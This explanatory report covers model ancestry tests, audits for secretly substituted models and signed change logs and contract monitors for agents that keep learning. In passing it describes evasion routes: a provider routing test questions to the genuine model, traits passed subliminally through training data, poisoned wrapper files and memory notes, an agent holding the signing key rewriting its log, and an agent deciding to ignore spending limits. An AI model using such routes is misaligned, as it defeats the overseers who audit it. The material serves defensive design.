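If Birch never recorded its fine-tuning, the chain of records can't show that Heron-Repair came from Heron 1.0. But a fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent, and researchers have developed statistical tests for this resemblance in the models' weights or answers.

The tests begin with a null hypothesis, roughly that the models are unrelated. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A very small p-value is evidence that the models are related.

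### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights, so the tester needs both files. The null hypothesis is that the two models started training from independent random weights. Two models trained on the same data still count as independent if each had its own random start.

The test uses the hidden units in each layer, which number in the thousands and each have their own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units together with their connections, the model gives the same answers as before. Two separately trained models therefore have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order. To compare Heron 1.0 with Heron-Repair, a tester would:

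1. Compare every unit in one layer of Heron 1.0 with every unit in the same layer of Heron-Repair, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest overall similarity.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
3. Convert that measurement into a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

Step 2 uses Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between two paired units. Suppose a layer has five units. If units 1, 2 and 3 pair with their counterparts and only 4 and 5 change places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 respectively, Σd² is 26 and r is −0.3. Five units are too few to be strong evidence, but thousands of units are very unlikely to be in nearly the same order by chance.

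Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens after it split from Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

Shared training data didn't cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts and applied four tests at four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

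The p-values are exact if the training method for one of the two models treats all hidden units alike, as common methods do. The test requires no assumptions about the other model. Alder knows how it trained Heron, so it can rely on a low p-value without trusting Birch.

A high p-value is less informative, because Birch could shuffle the hidden units after fine-tuning, which would remove the inherited order without changing how the model works. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version for models whose layers contain two matched sets of weights. As far as they know, shuffling one set without shuffling the other in the same way always changes the model's answers. The test pairs the units once with each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. This version has no mathematical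 guarantee, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be.

### Comparing the answers

Alder can't examine the weights if Birch offers Heron-Repair only through a website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only requires sending prompts and reading the replies. The test sends many short random prompts to both models and counts how often their replies start with the same token. It excludes prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way.

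Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test needs control models that are definitely not ancestors of Heron-Repair. For each control, the null hypothesis is that Heron-Repair agrees with Heron 1.0 no more often than it agrees with that control. The tester concludes that Heron-Repair derives from Heron 1.0 only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons.

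Suppose Heron-Repair agrees with Heron 1.0 on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

z = (0.45 − 0.35) / √(2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 3,000) ≈ 7.9

A value that high would almost never occur by chance. If the agreement with Heron 1.0 were only 36%, z would be about 0.8, which is not statistically significant.

Nikolić and colleagues used two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of claimed parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

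| Prompts per model | Larger models (1 to 4 billion weights): precision / recall | Smaller models (under 1 billion): precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. Testing with more prompts finds more true parents but also picks up slight similarities between unrelated models. At that precision, up to one identification in ten would be wrong, which is too many for a lawsuit. Precision rose to nearly 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance, as Alder could.

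The choice of controls strongly affects precision. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. If Alder used only general-purpose controls, an independent appliance-repair model might look like a descendant of any other repair model.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers drift away from its parent's. The true parent gave the most similar answers in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. But among the 21 models Zhu and colleagues studied, two independently trained models gave answers closer to Llama 2's, by one measure, than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is a programming model made from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues' weight test easily identified CodeLlama's ancestry.

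### More than one ancestor

Cedar's file descends from both Heron-Repair and Heron 1.0, and a merged model may have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the output test to return a set of ancestors. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the model in question. If one candidate is significantly closer than the rest, the test moves it to the set of ancestors and repeats the comparison with the remaining candidates. It stops when none of them is significantly closer than the others.

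Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set will contain, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%, every true ancestor among the candidates. The number of prompts depends on how much closer the ancestors are than the other candidates. If that gap halves, the test needs about four times as many prompts.

The evaluation covered 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion weights. In cases with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set the method returned contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model. But the other 48 candidates were chosen at random. A pool of close competitors trained on similar data would be a harder test, because unrelated models could then look like ancestors too. The two ancestors also came from a single line of descent, such as a parent and a grandparent, so the result is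 little evidence of how the method would perform on merged models.

The weight and output tests have different blind spots:

| What happened to the model | Weight test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Long fine-tuning | worked after 750 billion tokens | may miss the parent |
| Shuffling of hidden units | only the second version works | unaffected |
| Copying of some layers from another model | can identify the copied parts | can't say which parts match |
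| Distillation into a model with its own random start | counts the two as independent | may report a relationship |
| Deliberate noise in the answers | unaffected | may miss the parent |

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers. If Birch had distilled Heron 1.0 into a new model, Alder might find that the two models give similar answers but have unrelated weights. That would be a reason to ask Birch about its training data, though two models trained independently on similar text could also give similar answers.

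The copied-layers row comes from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues found the shared parts by comparing individual sets of weights. They also identified which layers Meta had probably kept when it cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

### Traits that pass between related models

Ancestry matters for safety as well as for licensing. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design. A teacher model receives an instruction, such as to be obsessed with cats, and then generates unrelated material, for example by continuing the number sequence 845, 778, 982. A student model trains only on these numbers. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats,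 although the numbers never mention them.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group has since found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. The trait passed from teacher to student mainly when the two shared a base model.

Suppose Birch buys computer-generated training text, checks it for anything suspicious and finds nothing. That result is less reassuring if the model that wrote the text also descends from Heron, because the text could then carry a trait that no reader would notice. With access to that model, Birch could use an ancestry test to check whether it descends from Heron.

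The follow-up's title attributes the effect to low-rank (LoRA) adapters. If this is right, shared ancestry is only part of the risk, and a training record should also state whether the trainer used an adapter. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the explanation hard to check for its models, so the follow-up concentrates on models with public weights.

When Dogwood trains its model on the agent's own job records, the teacher and student are related. If the agent's prompt included an instruction to favour one supplier, some of that preference might pass into the new weights, even through records of jobs that involved no orders. The experiments used material such as number sequences, so this is only a possibility. But Dogwood couldn't rule it out by deleting every record that mentions the supplier.

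### Checking which model answers

Customers who use a model through an interface may want to know whether it is the model they are paying for, since a provider can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. An ancestry test is not strict enough for this. If a customer pays for Heron 1.0 and receives Heron-Repair, the test will correctly identify a descendant of Heron but won't reveal the substitution.

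*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways in which a provider could evade an audit:

- serving a quantised version, whose answers are nearly the same
- substituting another model for only some requests, at random
- recognising test questions and sending those to the genuine model
- limiting the information that customers receive with each answer

A short audit can miss random substitution by chance. If a provider substitutes 10% of its answers, an auditor who sends 20 questions has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of receiving only genuine ones. Even if the auditor receives a substituted answer, it may look no different from a genuine one.

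*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor builds a fingerprint of the claimed model from a reference service, then tests the null hypothesis that the relay's answers are consistent with that fingerprint. The main benchmark has 16 models from 10 families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The experiments measure how often the test wrongly rejects an honest relay and how often it catches one that substitutes every answer. They also estimate the share of substituted answers when a relay mixes two models.

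The false-positive rate applies to relays that use the same configuration as the reference. A relay might serve the right model with different settings, such as an added instruction, and still fail. An auditor would have to rule this out before accusing anyone of fraud.

### The 24 questions

A fingerprint is useful only if different models produce different ones. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave 24 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and used each model's list of chosen letters as its fingerprint. The questions covered spatial understanding, the uses of objects, task planning, refusals, and pairs of similar actions of which only one was allowed.

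In July 2026, both models chose the sound answer to all 24 questions in each of three repetitions. Adding an instruction that pressed them to be efficient did not change their answers. The two fingerprints were identical, so this test would not have detected a provider replacing one model with the other.

The design made that outcome likely. Each question had a sound answer, which capable models tend to give. If two models each had a 99% chance of answering any given question soundly, independently of each other, they would both get all 24 right about 62% of the time. The sound answer was also always option A, because Qin and colleagues fixed the order so that a program could score the replies without a judge. A program that printed "A" 24 times would therefore have had the same fingerprint as both models.

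Qin and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of questions can certify only a model's answers to those questions. A longer test has the same limit, since two models can agree on every question in it and differ on the next one. A supplier who learns the questions can also prepare a substitute model to answer them. The result supports their proposal to base an agent's identity on a signed commitment instead of its behaviour, though they have a stake in that proposal.

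Qin and colleagues accept that a richer set of questions might still separate GPT-5.5 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The work of Nikolić and colleagues suggests how to write one. In their collection of smaller models, the most similar pair of pre-trained models agreed on 64% of random prompts, but on only 16% of prompts selected because models tended to disagree about them. Selecting prompts this way also cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500 without loss of accuracy.

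Qin and colleagues also argue that, when models are competent at the questions, the distance between their fingerprints doesn't show whether one has been substituted for another. This is true when a test records only whether each answer is sound. But two competent models can word their answers differently, and an output test can use those differences even if they have no bearing on safety.

### What happened between ancestor and descendant

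If Birch denied using Heron, Alder could compare the weights and get a p-value too small for coincidence to be a serious explanation. Alder would still have to show which model came first, because the test by Zhu and colleagues gives the same kind of result for a parent and child as for two models fine-tuned separately from a common ancestor. It could do so with the dated log entry for its signature on Heron 1.0, if that entry was older than any copy of Heron-Repair.

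The comparison wouldn't reveal which repair records Birch used, whether it had permission to use them, or how many rounds of training it ran. An ancestry test would probably also miss a training round as short as the one that restored normal behaviour in OpenAI's misaligned model.

Dogwood would have the same difficulty with its own updates. If it trained the model five times and lost its records, the weights could show that the latest version descended from Heron, but not what Dogwood had taught it in the third update. A weight test would reveal nothing about the agent's notes and skills.

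## Logging the changes of an agent that keeps learning

Dogwood wouldn't have to work out its agent's history from the weights if it had recorded every change as it happened. The record would need to cover ordinary files as well as training, because much of what an agent learns ends up in those files.

### Where an agent stores what it learns

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article, uses the term continual learning for deployed systems that turn their own experience into lasting improvements. An improvement may go into the agent's memory, its instructions or its weights. Dogwood's agent has these parts:

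| Part | Example | When it changes | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | a note that a customer's boiler leaks | after most jobs | yes |
| Skills | how to order a pump from the second supplier | after some successful jobs | yes |
| Prompts | an instruction to confirm large orders | when staff or the agent edit them | yes |
| Surrounding code and settings | the script that builds each prompt and formats each answer | with software updates | yes |
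| Adapter | extra weights trained on job records | after a small training run | no |
| Full weights | Cedar's model, retrained | after a larger training run | no |

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent that learned by writing skills as short programs for the computer game Minecraft. A language model wrote each program, received the game's feedback and error messages, and revised the program until it passed the model's own check. The agent then stored the program in a library and could combine it with other skills later, even in a new Minecraft world.

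NVIDIA's *ASPIRE* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. The system writes a control program, examines recordings of the robot's attempts, tries variations, and adds the repairs that work to a skill library. It averaged 99% success across the 80 tasks of the LIBERO-Pro benchmark, and could also do longer tasks that it hadn't practised. Skills learned in simulation reduced the effort of programming a real robot with a different body, so a log for that robot would have to show where each skill came from. The system also performed better with a better underlying model. The same library can therefore produce different behaviour when the model changes, so a log has to identify both the library and the model.

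Changing the weights after deployment is less common. In *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) note that developers usually freeze a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) before release and retrain it only when its performance drops.

Several newer projects update weights from live use. In AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying*, a fleet of robots sends records of its work, including people's corrections, to a shared store. The developer trains one model on these records and sends it back to the fleet. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents continual learning as a service for language-model agents. According to gentic.news, a system called OpenClaw-RL trains in the background and swaps in new weights while the agent is serving users. Two answers a minute apart may come from different weights, so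 a useful log has to link each answer to the version of the weights that produced it. A store of examples like AgiBot's doesn't provide this link by itself, nor does it show which examples went into which update.

### A signed entry for every change

Suppose Dogwood installs a logger, a program that sits between the agent and its files. Whenever any part of the agent state changes, the logger signs an entry. With invented digests, the latest one looks like this:

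```
entry:           1,204
old state:       sha256: 3f6a...
new state:       sha256: b90c...
cause:           job 871, agent wrote skill "second supplier"
authority:       rule 4, agent may add skills without approval
time:            2026-09-14 10:42 UTC
previous entry:  sha256: 77e1...
signed by:       logger
```

The last digest chains the entries together, much as Atlas chains its records of training steps. The two state digests each combine the digests of the agent's parts:

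state = H(weights, adapters, prompts, memory, skills, tools, surrounding code)

When the agent writes a skill, the logger hashes the new file and reuses the stored digests of everything else.

In the spring, Dogwood's manager approves the agent and saves its state digest. In the autumn, an auditor starts from that digest, checks every signature, and confirms that each entry starts from the state where the previous one ended. The auditor then hashes the agent on Dogwood's machine. If the result differs from the final digest in the log, the agent has changed in a way the log didn't record.

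Testing the agent's behaviour can't replace this check. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that if an authorised update and an unauthorised one produce exactly the same agent, a test that examines only that agent can't tell them apart. The entry above records the update itself, including whether anyone at Dogwood authorised orders from the second supplier.

If the new skill turns out to be faulty, staff can also use the log to see which job led to it and which jobs came afterwards. If Dogwood has kept the old files, it can go back to the state before entry 1,204.

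### The cost of hashing each change

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 GB. The table assumes that Dogwood's computer hashes 1 GB per second.

| What changes | Data to hash | Time | Storage for a year of daily versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 140 seconds | 51 TB |
| An adapter | 100 MB | 0.1 seconds | 36.5 GB |
| A note in memory | 2 KB | 0.000002 seconds | under 1 MB |

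Hashing the full weights after a daily update takes little of the day. With hourly updates, it would take about 4% of each hour, and with an update every minute, it would not finish before the next update. The assumed speed may be optimistic. At the slowest speed in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, about a third of a gigabyte per second, hashing 140 GB would take seven minutes, although a GPU would be much faster.

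Logging an agent that learns through adapters is therefore 1,400 times faster in this example. This assumes that nobody has changed the base weights since the logger last hashed them, and checking that takes another 140 seconds.

### Unsigned files around signed weights

A log that covers only the weights and adapters would miss the wrapper around the model and the configuration files that hold the wrapper's settings. The wrapper is a script that turns a user's request into a prompt and may edit the model's answer before the user sees it.

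In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) experimented on 15 text and image models and altered what users saw by changing only these files. The weights stayed the same, so a signature on them would still have matched. In one version, the behaviour depended on the wrapper and the configuration together, so someone inspecting each file separately would be less likely to notice it.

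An OpenSSF signature on Cedar's folder would cover any configuration file Cedar shipped, but not the wrapper Dogwood wrote. Dogwood's state digest should therefore include every file that can affect an answer. The digest would then reveal later changes to the wrapper, though not whether the wrapper was already malicious when the manager approved it.

### How the Cognitive Continuity Test checks an update

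A signed entry records that a change took place, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it. A test by He and Yu checks a proposed change against a written policy. They divide the agent's state into seven parts: its event history, memories, knowledge, beliefs, relationships, governing rules and description of itself. This state excludes the model's weights and the software that produces its answers.

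For each update, the checker receives the old state, the new state and a signed package of evidence. It then asks whether:

- the update starts from the expected old state and has a valid receipt from the storage service;
- applying the listed changes to the old state gives exactly the new one;
- the people or programs that signed the changes had authority under the old state's rules;
- the sources exist and match their digests;
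- the update preserves earlier history and backdates nothing;
- the evidence supports each changed belief or relationship, and no protected rule has changed.

Using the old state's rules is a sensible precaution, because an update that gave the agent more authority could otherwise approve itself.

The verdict on an update is valid, invalid or indeterminate. Suppose the agent tries to record that a customer has used Dogwood 12 times. If the job records show three visits, the update is invalid. If the records are missing, it is indeterminate, and Dogwood can try again once it finds them.

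He and Yu built the checker and tested it on 1,152 generated updates that they hadn't used to set up the comparison methods. The updates covered 24 kinds of change, and the checker gave the intended verdict every time. In the main part of the test, a simple comparison of the old and new text accepted 60% of the invalid updates, and a check of ancestry alone accepted 80%.

The same written policy determined both the right answers and the checker's rules, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. He and Yu present it as proof that the program follows its specification, not that it would beat another system given the same evidence. They did not test a working agent. To represent a change of model, they changed only the model's name in the record and ran no model.

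Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A typical check took 6.2 milliseconds, and one with 256 changes, 256 sources and 32 outside approvals took 173 milliseconds. These times exclude fetching the evidence, storing the result and obtaining the approvals. A deployment would also need a way to put a valid update into use while preventing a competing update from taking effect at the same moment. The researchers have specified this mechanism but haven't built it.

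The test excludes weights, so Dogwood would have to log them separately. A different model may give different answers even if the state is unchanged, He and Yu warn.

### Weight changes that people can read and withdraw

An entry for a training run can give two weight digests, but a reader cannot work out from them what the model learned. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, avoids this problem by restricting what a network can learn. His method is for organisations that apply the same published rule and have private evidence of exceptions to it.

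The method first converts the rule into a small neural network that makes exactly the same decisions. An organisation then proposes an exception by filling in fixed fields, for example "for this part, in this range, reject above this voltage". A neutral body calculates the matching weight change itself and writes it into units reserved for that organisation. The log can then record in words what the change means, and anyone can check that the weights match that description.

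The organisation can also withdraw the exception exactly, because O'Hare's method overwrites the reserved weights and later writes back their old values. Adding a number to a weight and subtracting it again can leave a rounding error. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 0.123 + 10 rounds to 10.1, and subtracting 10 leaves 0.1 instead of 0.123.

In tests on synthetic data with 30 records per organisation, the method made 96.6% of decisions correctly, compared with 91.7% for the unchanged rule. O'Hare drew the true exceptions from the forms the method could express, which gave the method an advantage. It did worse with ten records. In a small trial, a language model with access to the records was about as accurate as the method.

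One of the test networks had 79 parameters. O'Hare also concedes that a table of exceptions would make the same decisions when the network only encodes a rule. His approach shows that a weight change can be readable and reversible if designers limit it in advance. Ordinary training of Heron has no such limits, so nobody could describe the result in a few fields.

### Identities tied to code or weights

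Two other designs use a digest as the agent's identity. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies an agent by a commitment to its program code and records the commitment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The agent proves to others that it is running the committed program without showing them the code, which is meant to stop anyone from substituting another program under the same name. The researchers built a prototype.

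Such an identity is awkward to define for an agent that learns. If Dogwood's skill library were outside the committed program, the agent could learn to use a new supplier and keep the same identity, but if it were inside, the agent would have to register a new identity for each new skill.

In Suzuki's small agent, the weights are calculated from the agent's private key, so a different set of weights would fail the check. Any training would break this link, so the agent can't learn by changing its weights. It does have a short-term state of 16 numbers that changes, and it signs each new state and chains it to the last. This makes it the closest of these designs to a working state log. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test blockchain, with two restarts and no rejected updates. In a scripted test, the blockchain rejected a substituted set of weights.

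### Fresh evidence before an important action

A business partner may want to check Dogwood's agent without reading its whole log. In *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Jiang and Wang (2025) consider agents whose models, tools and policies change while a connection stays open. They require that the other party be able to get fresh evidence of the agent's current state, tied to that connection, before an important action. They also say the agent should be able to provide this evidence without setting up the connection again.

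A pump supplier could then ask for evidence before accepting a £2,000 order. The draft doesn't say how to produce the evidence, and it expired in May 2026. An IETF working group has since included the idea in its own list of requirements. That list, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), adds that the other party should ideally be able to check that every configuration change followed an agreed policy. As far as Mihalcea knows, no current system can guarantee this. A separate draft by Messous (2026) defines a version of an existing attestation format for AI agents.

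The proposals have reached different stages:

| Proposal | What it covers | Built | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Yu | explicit state without weights | checker for proposed updates | on generated records, with no working agent |
| O'Hare | declared weight changes | yes | on synthetic data and a published rule for transistors |
| Lin and colleagues | program code and the agent's owner | prototype | for speed and cost |
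| Suzuki | 416 fixed weights and a changing short-term state | yes | for 2.36 days on a test blockchain |
| Jiang and Wang | the agent's platform, model, tools and policies | no | no |

### A poisoned note with a correct entry

Suppose a customer falsely tells Dogwood's agent that the usual supplier has gone out of business, and recommends another that the customer owns. The agent stores the claim as a fact. The logger still correctly records both digests, the customer's message as the cause, and the rule that lets the agent write notes.

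He and Yu acknowledge that authentic but poisoned input can pass their checks. Dogwood could help prevent this with a stricter policy that requires a message from the supplier itself before the agent changes what it believes about that supplier. Under that policy, the update would be indeterminate. The policy relies on software recognising the claim in an ordinary message, which He and Yu didn't test.

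The log is more useful once someone discovers the lie. Staff can find the false note, but they also need to find any skill the agent wrote because of it. He and Yu cite MemLineage, a system that links each memory to the ones it came from and uses those links to restrict sensitive actions. If the logger doesn't record that the agent read the false note, the resulting skill will look unrelated, and staff may miss it during the clean-up.

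### A change made outside the logger

An employee with administrator access could edit the wrapper without going through the logger, so the log would have no entry for the edit. If the state digest covers the wrapper, the next full check will show a mismatch, but not who made the change or why.

The employee could also restore the original before that check. If Dogwood hashes the agent once an hour and the altered wrapper runs for 20 minutes at a random time, the check has a one-in-three chance of catching it. An employee who knows the schedule can avoid the check. Mihalcea's document describes the same gap between checking and use, and concludes that more frequent checks can shorten the gap but not remove it.

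The computer that reports the digest may also be untrustworthy. *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that most methods of authenticating software rely on the host machine, which can substitute a program or forge its output. If Dogwood rented that machine, the log would be only as reliable as the company that owned the machine.

### An agent that can write its own log

If the agent can use the logger's signing key, chaining gives little protection. The agent could alter entry 900, recalculate the chain through the 304 entries that follow, and sign them all again. An auditor would see an unbroken log. Only someone who had saved a later digest elsewhere would notice.

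Dogwood should therefore run the logger under a separate account with its own key, and regularly send the latest entry's digest to an outside transparency log. The design by He and Yu similarly has a storage service sign the receipts, but its guarantee fails if that service is dishonest.

Even with separate keys, some fields would depend on the agent. The logger can detect that the agent wrote a skill during job 871 and that rule 4 allowed it. But any reason given in the entry, such as "the usual supplier had no stock", comes from the agent and may be wrong. Dogwood could mark such fields as claims and, in this case, store the stock page with the entry so that an auditor can compare the two.

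### A deletion required by law

Suppose a customer has a legal right to make Dogwood erase her personal data. Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so Dogwood can keep her messages in a separate store and put only their digests in the log. When it deletes a message, the digest stays and the chain still matches. He and Yu allow for this with authorised tombstones, markers that preserve an old entry's digest and place in the history.

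A digest of a short note can still reveal the note. If a note contains only a phone number with nine unknown digits, there are a billion possibilities, and a computer that tries ten million a second will find the number within 100 seconds. The logger can prevent this by hashing each note together with a long random value, which Dogwood deletes along with the note.

When someone deletes a note, Dogwood also has to remove it from the saved copies it uses to restore earlier states, so it can no longer restore those states exactly. An auditor can see that an authorised person deleted something, but can't check whether the agent had interpreted the deleted note correctly.

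If Dogwood trained the model on the customer's messages, erasing the files does not remove the messages' influence on the weights. If it trained an adapter, Dogwood could discard it and train a new one without her messages. If it changed the full weights, it could restore the last version from before that training, which the log would identify, and repeat the later updates, though the repeated training might not produce the same agent.

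### What a complete list leaves unknown

Even if Dogwood's log contains every change and each one was properly authorised, the changes can add up to a result nobody intended. For example, if a rule lets each update raise the agent's spending limit by at most 5%, 50 permitted updates can raise a £100 limit to about £1,147.

Some properties do carry over from single updates to a whole chain, as He and Yu prove. If every update preserves all earlier history, the last state preserves the history of the first. A cap on the size of each change doesn't carry over. Dogwood could fix the problem in the spending example with an absolute limit, but it has no equally simple measure of how cautious its agent is.

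Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, considers gradual drift of this kind a greater concern than a sudden failure, because each step may look reasonable. He proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c how strongly it affects the rest, r how easily someone can reverse the change, and o how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. With Tallam's example values, memory scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.6 ≈ 0.61. Weights change less often but score 0.90, and the agent's written description of itself scores 0.02. Tallam chose these values as illustrations and didn't measure them, but they suggest that the number of log entries is a poor guide to risk, since one weight update may matter more than a hundred edits to a prompt.

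Tallam also tested whether restoring an agent's instructions restores its behaviour. He changed the instructions of a GPT-4.1-mini agent from careful to decisive, let it build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then put the original instructions back. Another model scored how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the instructions were restored, so the share of the shift that remained was

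(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test used only five tasks, and an agent with notes about impatient users might reasonably keep its answers brisk. A larger pilot with two other models compared the wording and meaning of the answers directly. The answers still differed greatly from the originals after the same kind of reversal, but Tallam cautions that adding any text to the model's input might have had this effect.

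In Dogwood's log, a reversal like this would look partly successful, because the digest of the prompt would match the spring version but the digest of the memory would not. An auditor could see exactly which notes remained, but would have to test the agent to learn how much they still affected its answers.

*AI Identity* (2026) defines an agent's identity as the relationship between what someone declares the agent to be and what others observe it doing. The state digest that Dogwood's manager saved in the spring identifies one approved state exactly, but it doesn't show which later states the manager would also have approved.

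## Identity commitments that leave the weights out

Dogwood's manager could approve a set of limits instead of one exact state. The agent would then count as the same agent as long as it kept to those limits, whatever it learned. In July 2026, Qin and colleagues proposed this for robots that keep learning after deployment, and called such a robot a governable individual. Its competence may change without bound, but widening its authority requires a signed change on a public record.

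Qin and colleagues argue that provenance can't show what a learning agent has become, and that a robot's permissions may date from before it acquired its newer skills or moved to a different body. They therefore base the agent's identity on a signed commitment that leaves out the weights. They compare the agent to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of a ship whose owners replace every plank, and hold that the commitment, rather than the parts, keeps the agent the same individual.

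### What the digest covers

Before deployment, the operator writes a contract that sets out what the agent is for and what it may do. The agent's identity digest is a hash of that contract. Dogwood's contract might look like this, simplified:

```
mandate:            book appliance repairs and order parts
red lines:          never tell customers how to work on gas pipes
authority ceiling:  orders up to £500 each, from registered dealers;
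                    no refunds
capability roster:  edit the calendar, search catalogues, place orders
memory schema:      job notes and contact details, no card numbers
embodiment rights:  Dogwood's office computer
update keys:        the manager's key
audit policy:       log every action, keep the log for three years
```

Qin and colleagues list these eight fields. The digest doesn't cover the weights, the notes in memory or the text of the skills. Adding a job note therefore leaves the digest unchanged, but permission to store card numbers would change the memory schema, which would change the digest. The capability roster presumably lists kinds of action rather than individual skills, because otherwise the digest would change whenever the agent learned a new one.

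A contract has no effect unless something enforces it, so the design puts a monitor between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor takes these steps:

1. It works out the action's effect, meaning what the action would read, write, change or spend.
2. It compares that effect with the contract.
3. If the effect is inside the contract, it lets the action through and adds it to a signed log. Otherwise it refuses.

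The monitor ignores an action's name. If a skill named "update job notes" also tried to issue a refund, the monitor would block it. It never examines the weights or uses the model to decide what the contract permits, so it works the same way after the model changes.

Qin and colleagues claim that the agent can't exceed its committed authority, however bad its judgement becomes, as long as the monitor correctly identifies what each action does.

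That condition is realistic only if the agent has a limited number of ways to act. A simple program can check an order if Dogwood's agent places it through a form with fields for the part, the dealer and the price. But if the agent can run any script it writes, Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, implies that no program can correctly judge the effect of every script. Qin and colleagues accept this limit and recommend a restricted set of actions, so Dogwood would have to give up some of the agent's flexibility to get the guarantee.

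### Which changes need a signature

A change inside the contract goes ahead without anyone's approval. To widen the contract, the operator has to sign a transaction called MODIFY, which produces a new digest and goes into a public log. For Dogwood's agent, the rules would work like this:

| Event | Who has to approve it? | Identity digest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notes that a boiler leaks | nobody | unchanged |
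| It learns to order from a second registered dealer | nobody | unchanged |
| Dogwood retrains the weights on job records | nobody, if the agent's authority stays the same | unchanged |
| A new skill needs to issue refunds | the manager | changes |
| Dogwood replaces Heron with another laboratory's model | the manager | changes |
| Dogwood moves the agent into a warehouse robot | the manager | changes |
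| Dogwood goes back to an earlier contract | the manager signed it at the time | returns to the earlier value |

The contract the manager signed allows any registered dealer, so Dogwood could use it to show that somebody had authorised the agent to buy from the second supplier. If the contract had named only the usual supplier, the monitor would have blocked the first order and the manager would have had to decide.

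Memory needs care because an agent may turn a single experience into a general rule. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grip lower on a glass shelf that flexes. That is harmless, but a remembered rule to override the grip limits whenever it is uncertain would give the robot new authority. Dogwood's agent might similarly conclude that urgent jobs justify ignoring the price limit. It could store that conclusion, but the monitor would still refuse an order for £600. The same check applies to skills that one agent copies from another. Whether the receiving agent can use them depends on its own contract, not on the sender's reputation.

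A change of model is less clear. The rules treat a new supplier as a change to the commitment, but the eight fields don't include the model's supplier, so Dogwood would have to add a line for the supplier. An update from the existing supplier can go ahead under the old digest after a trial on a small part of the fleet. Dogwood could therefore install Heron 1.2 without a signature even if it behaved very differently from the current version, but would need a signature to switch to a rival model that behaved almost identically.

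A signature rule also can't help if a supplier runs the model on its own computers and secretly replaces it. The 24-question test didn't distinguish between two companies' models, and Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting a determined supplier will take cryptographic or hardware evidence. Dogwood is better placed because it holds Cedar's file and can hash it, but it would still want an ordinary weight digest alongside the commitment.

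### How the proposal compares with existing mechanisms

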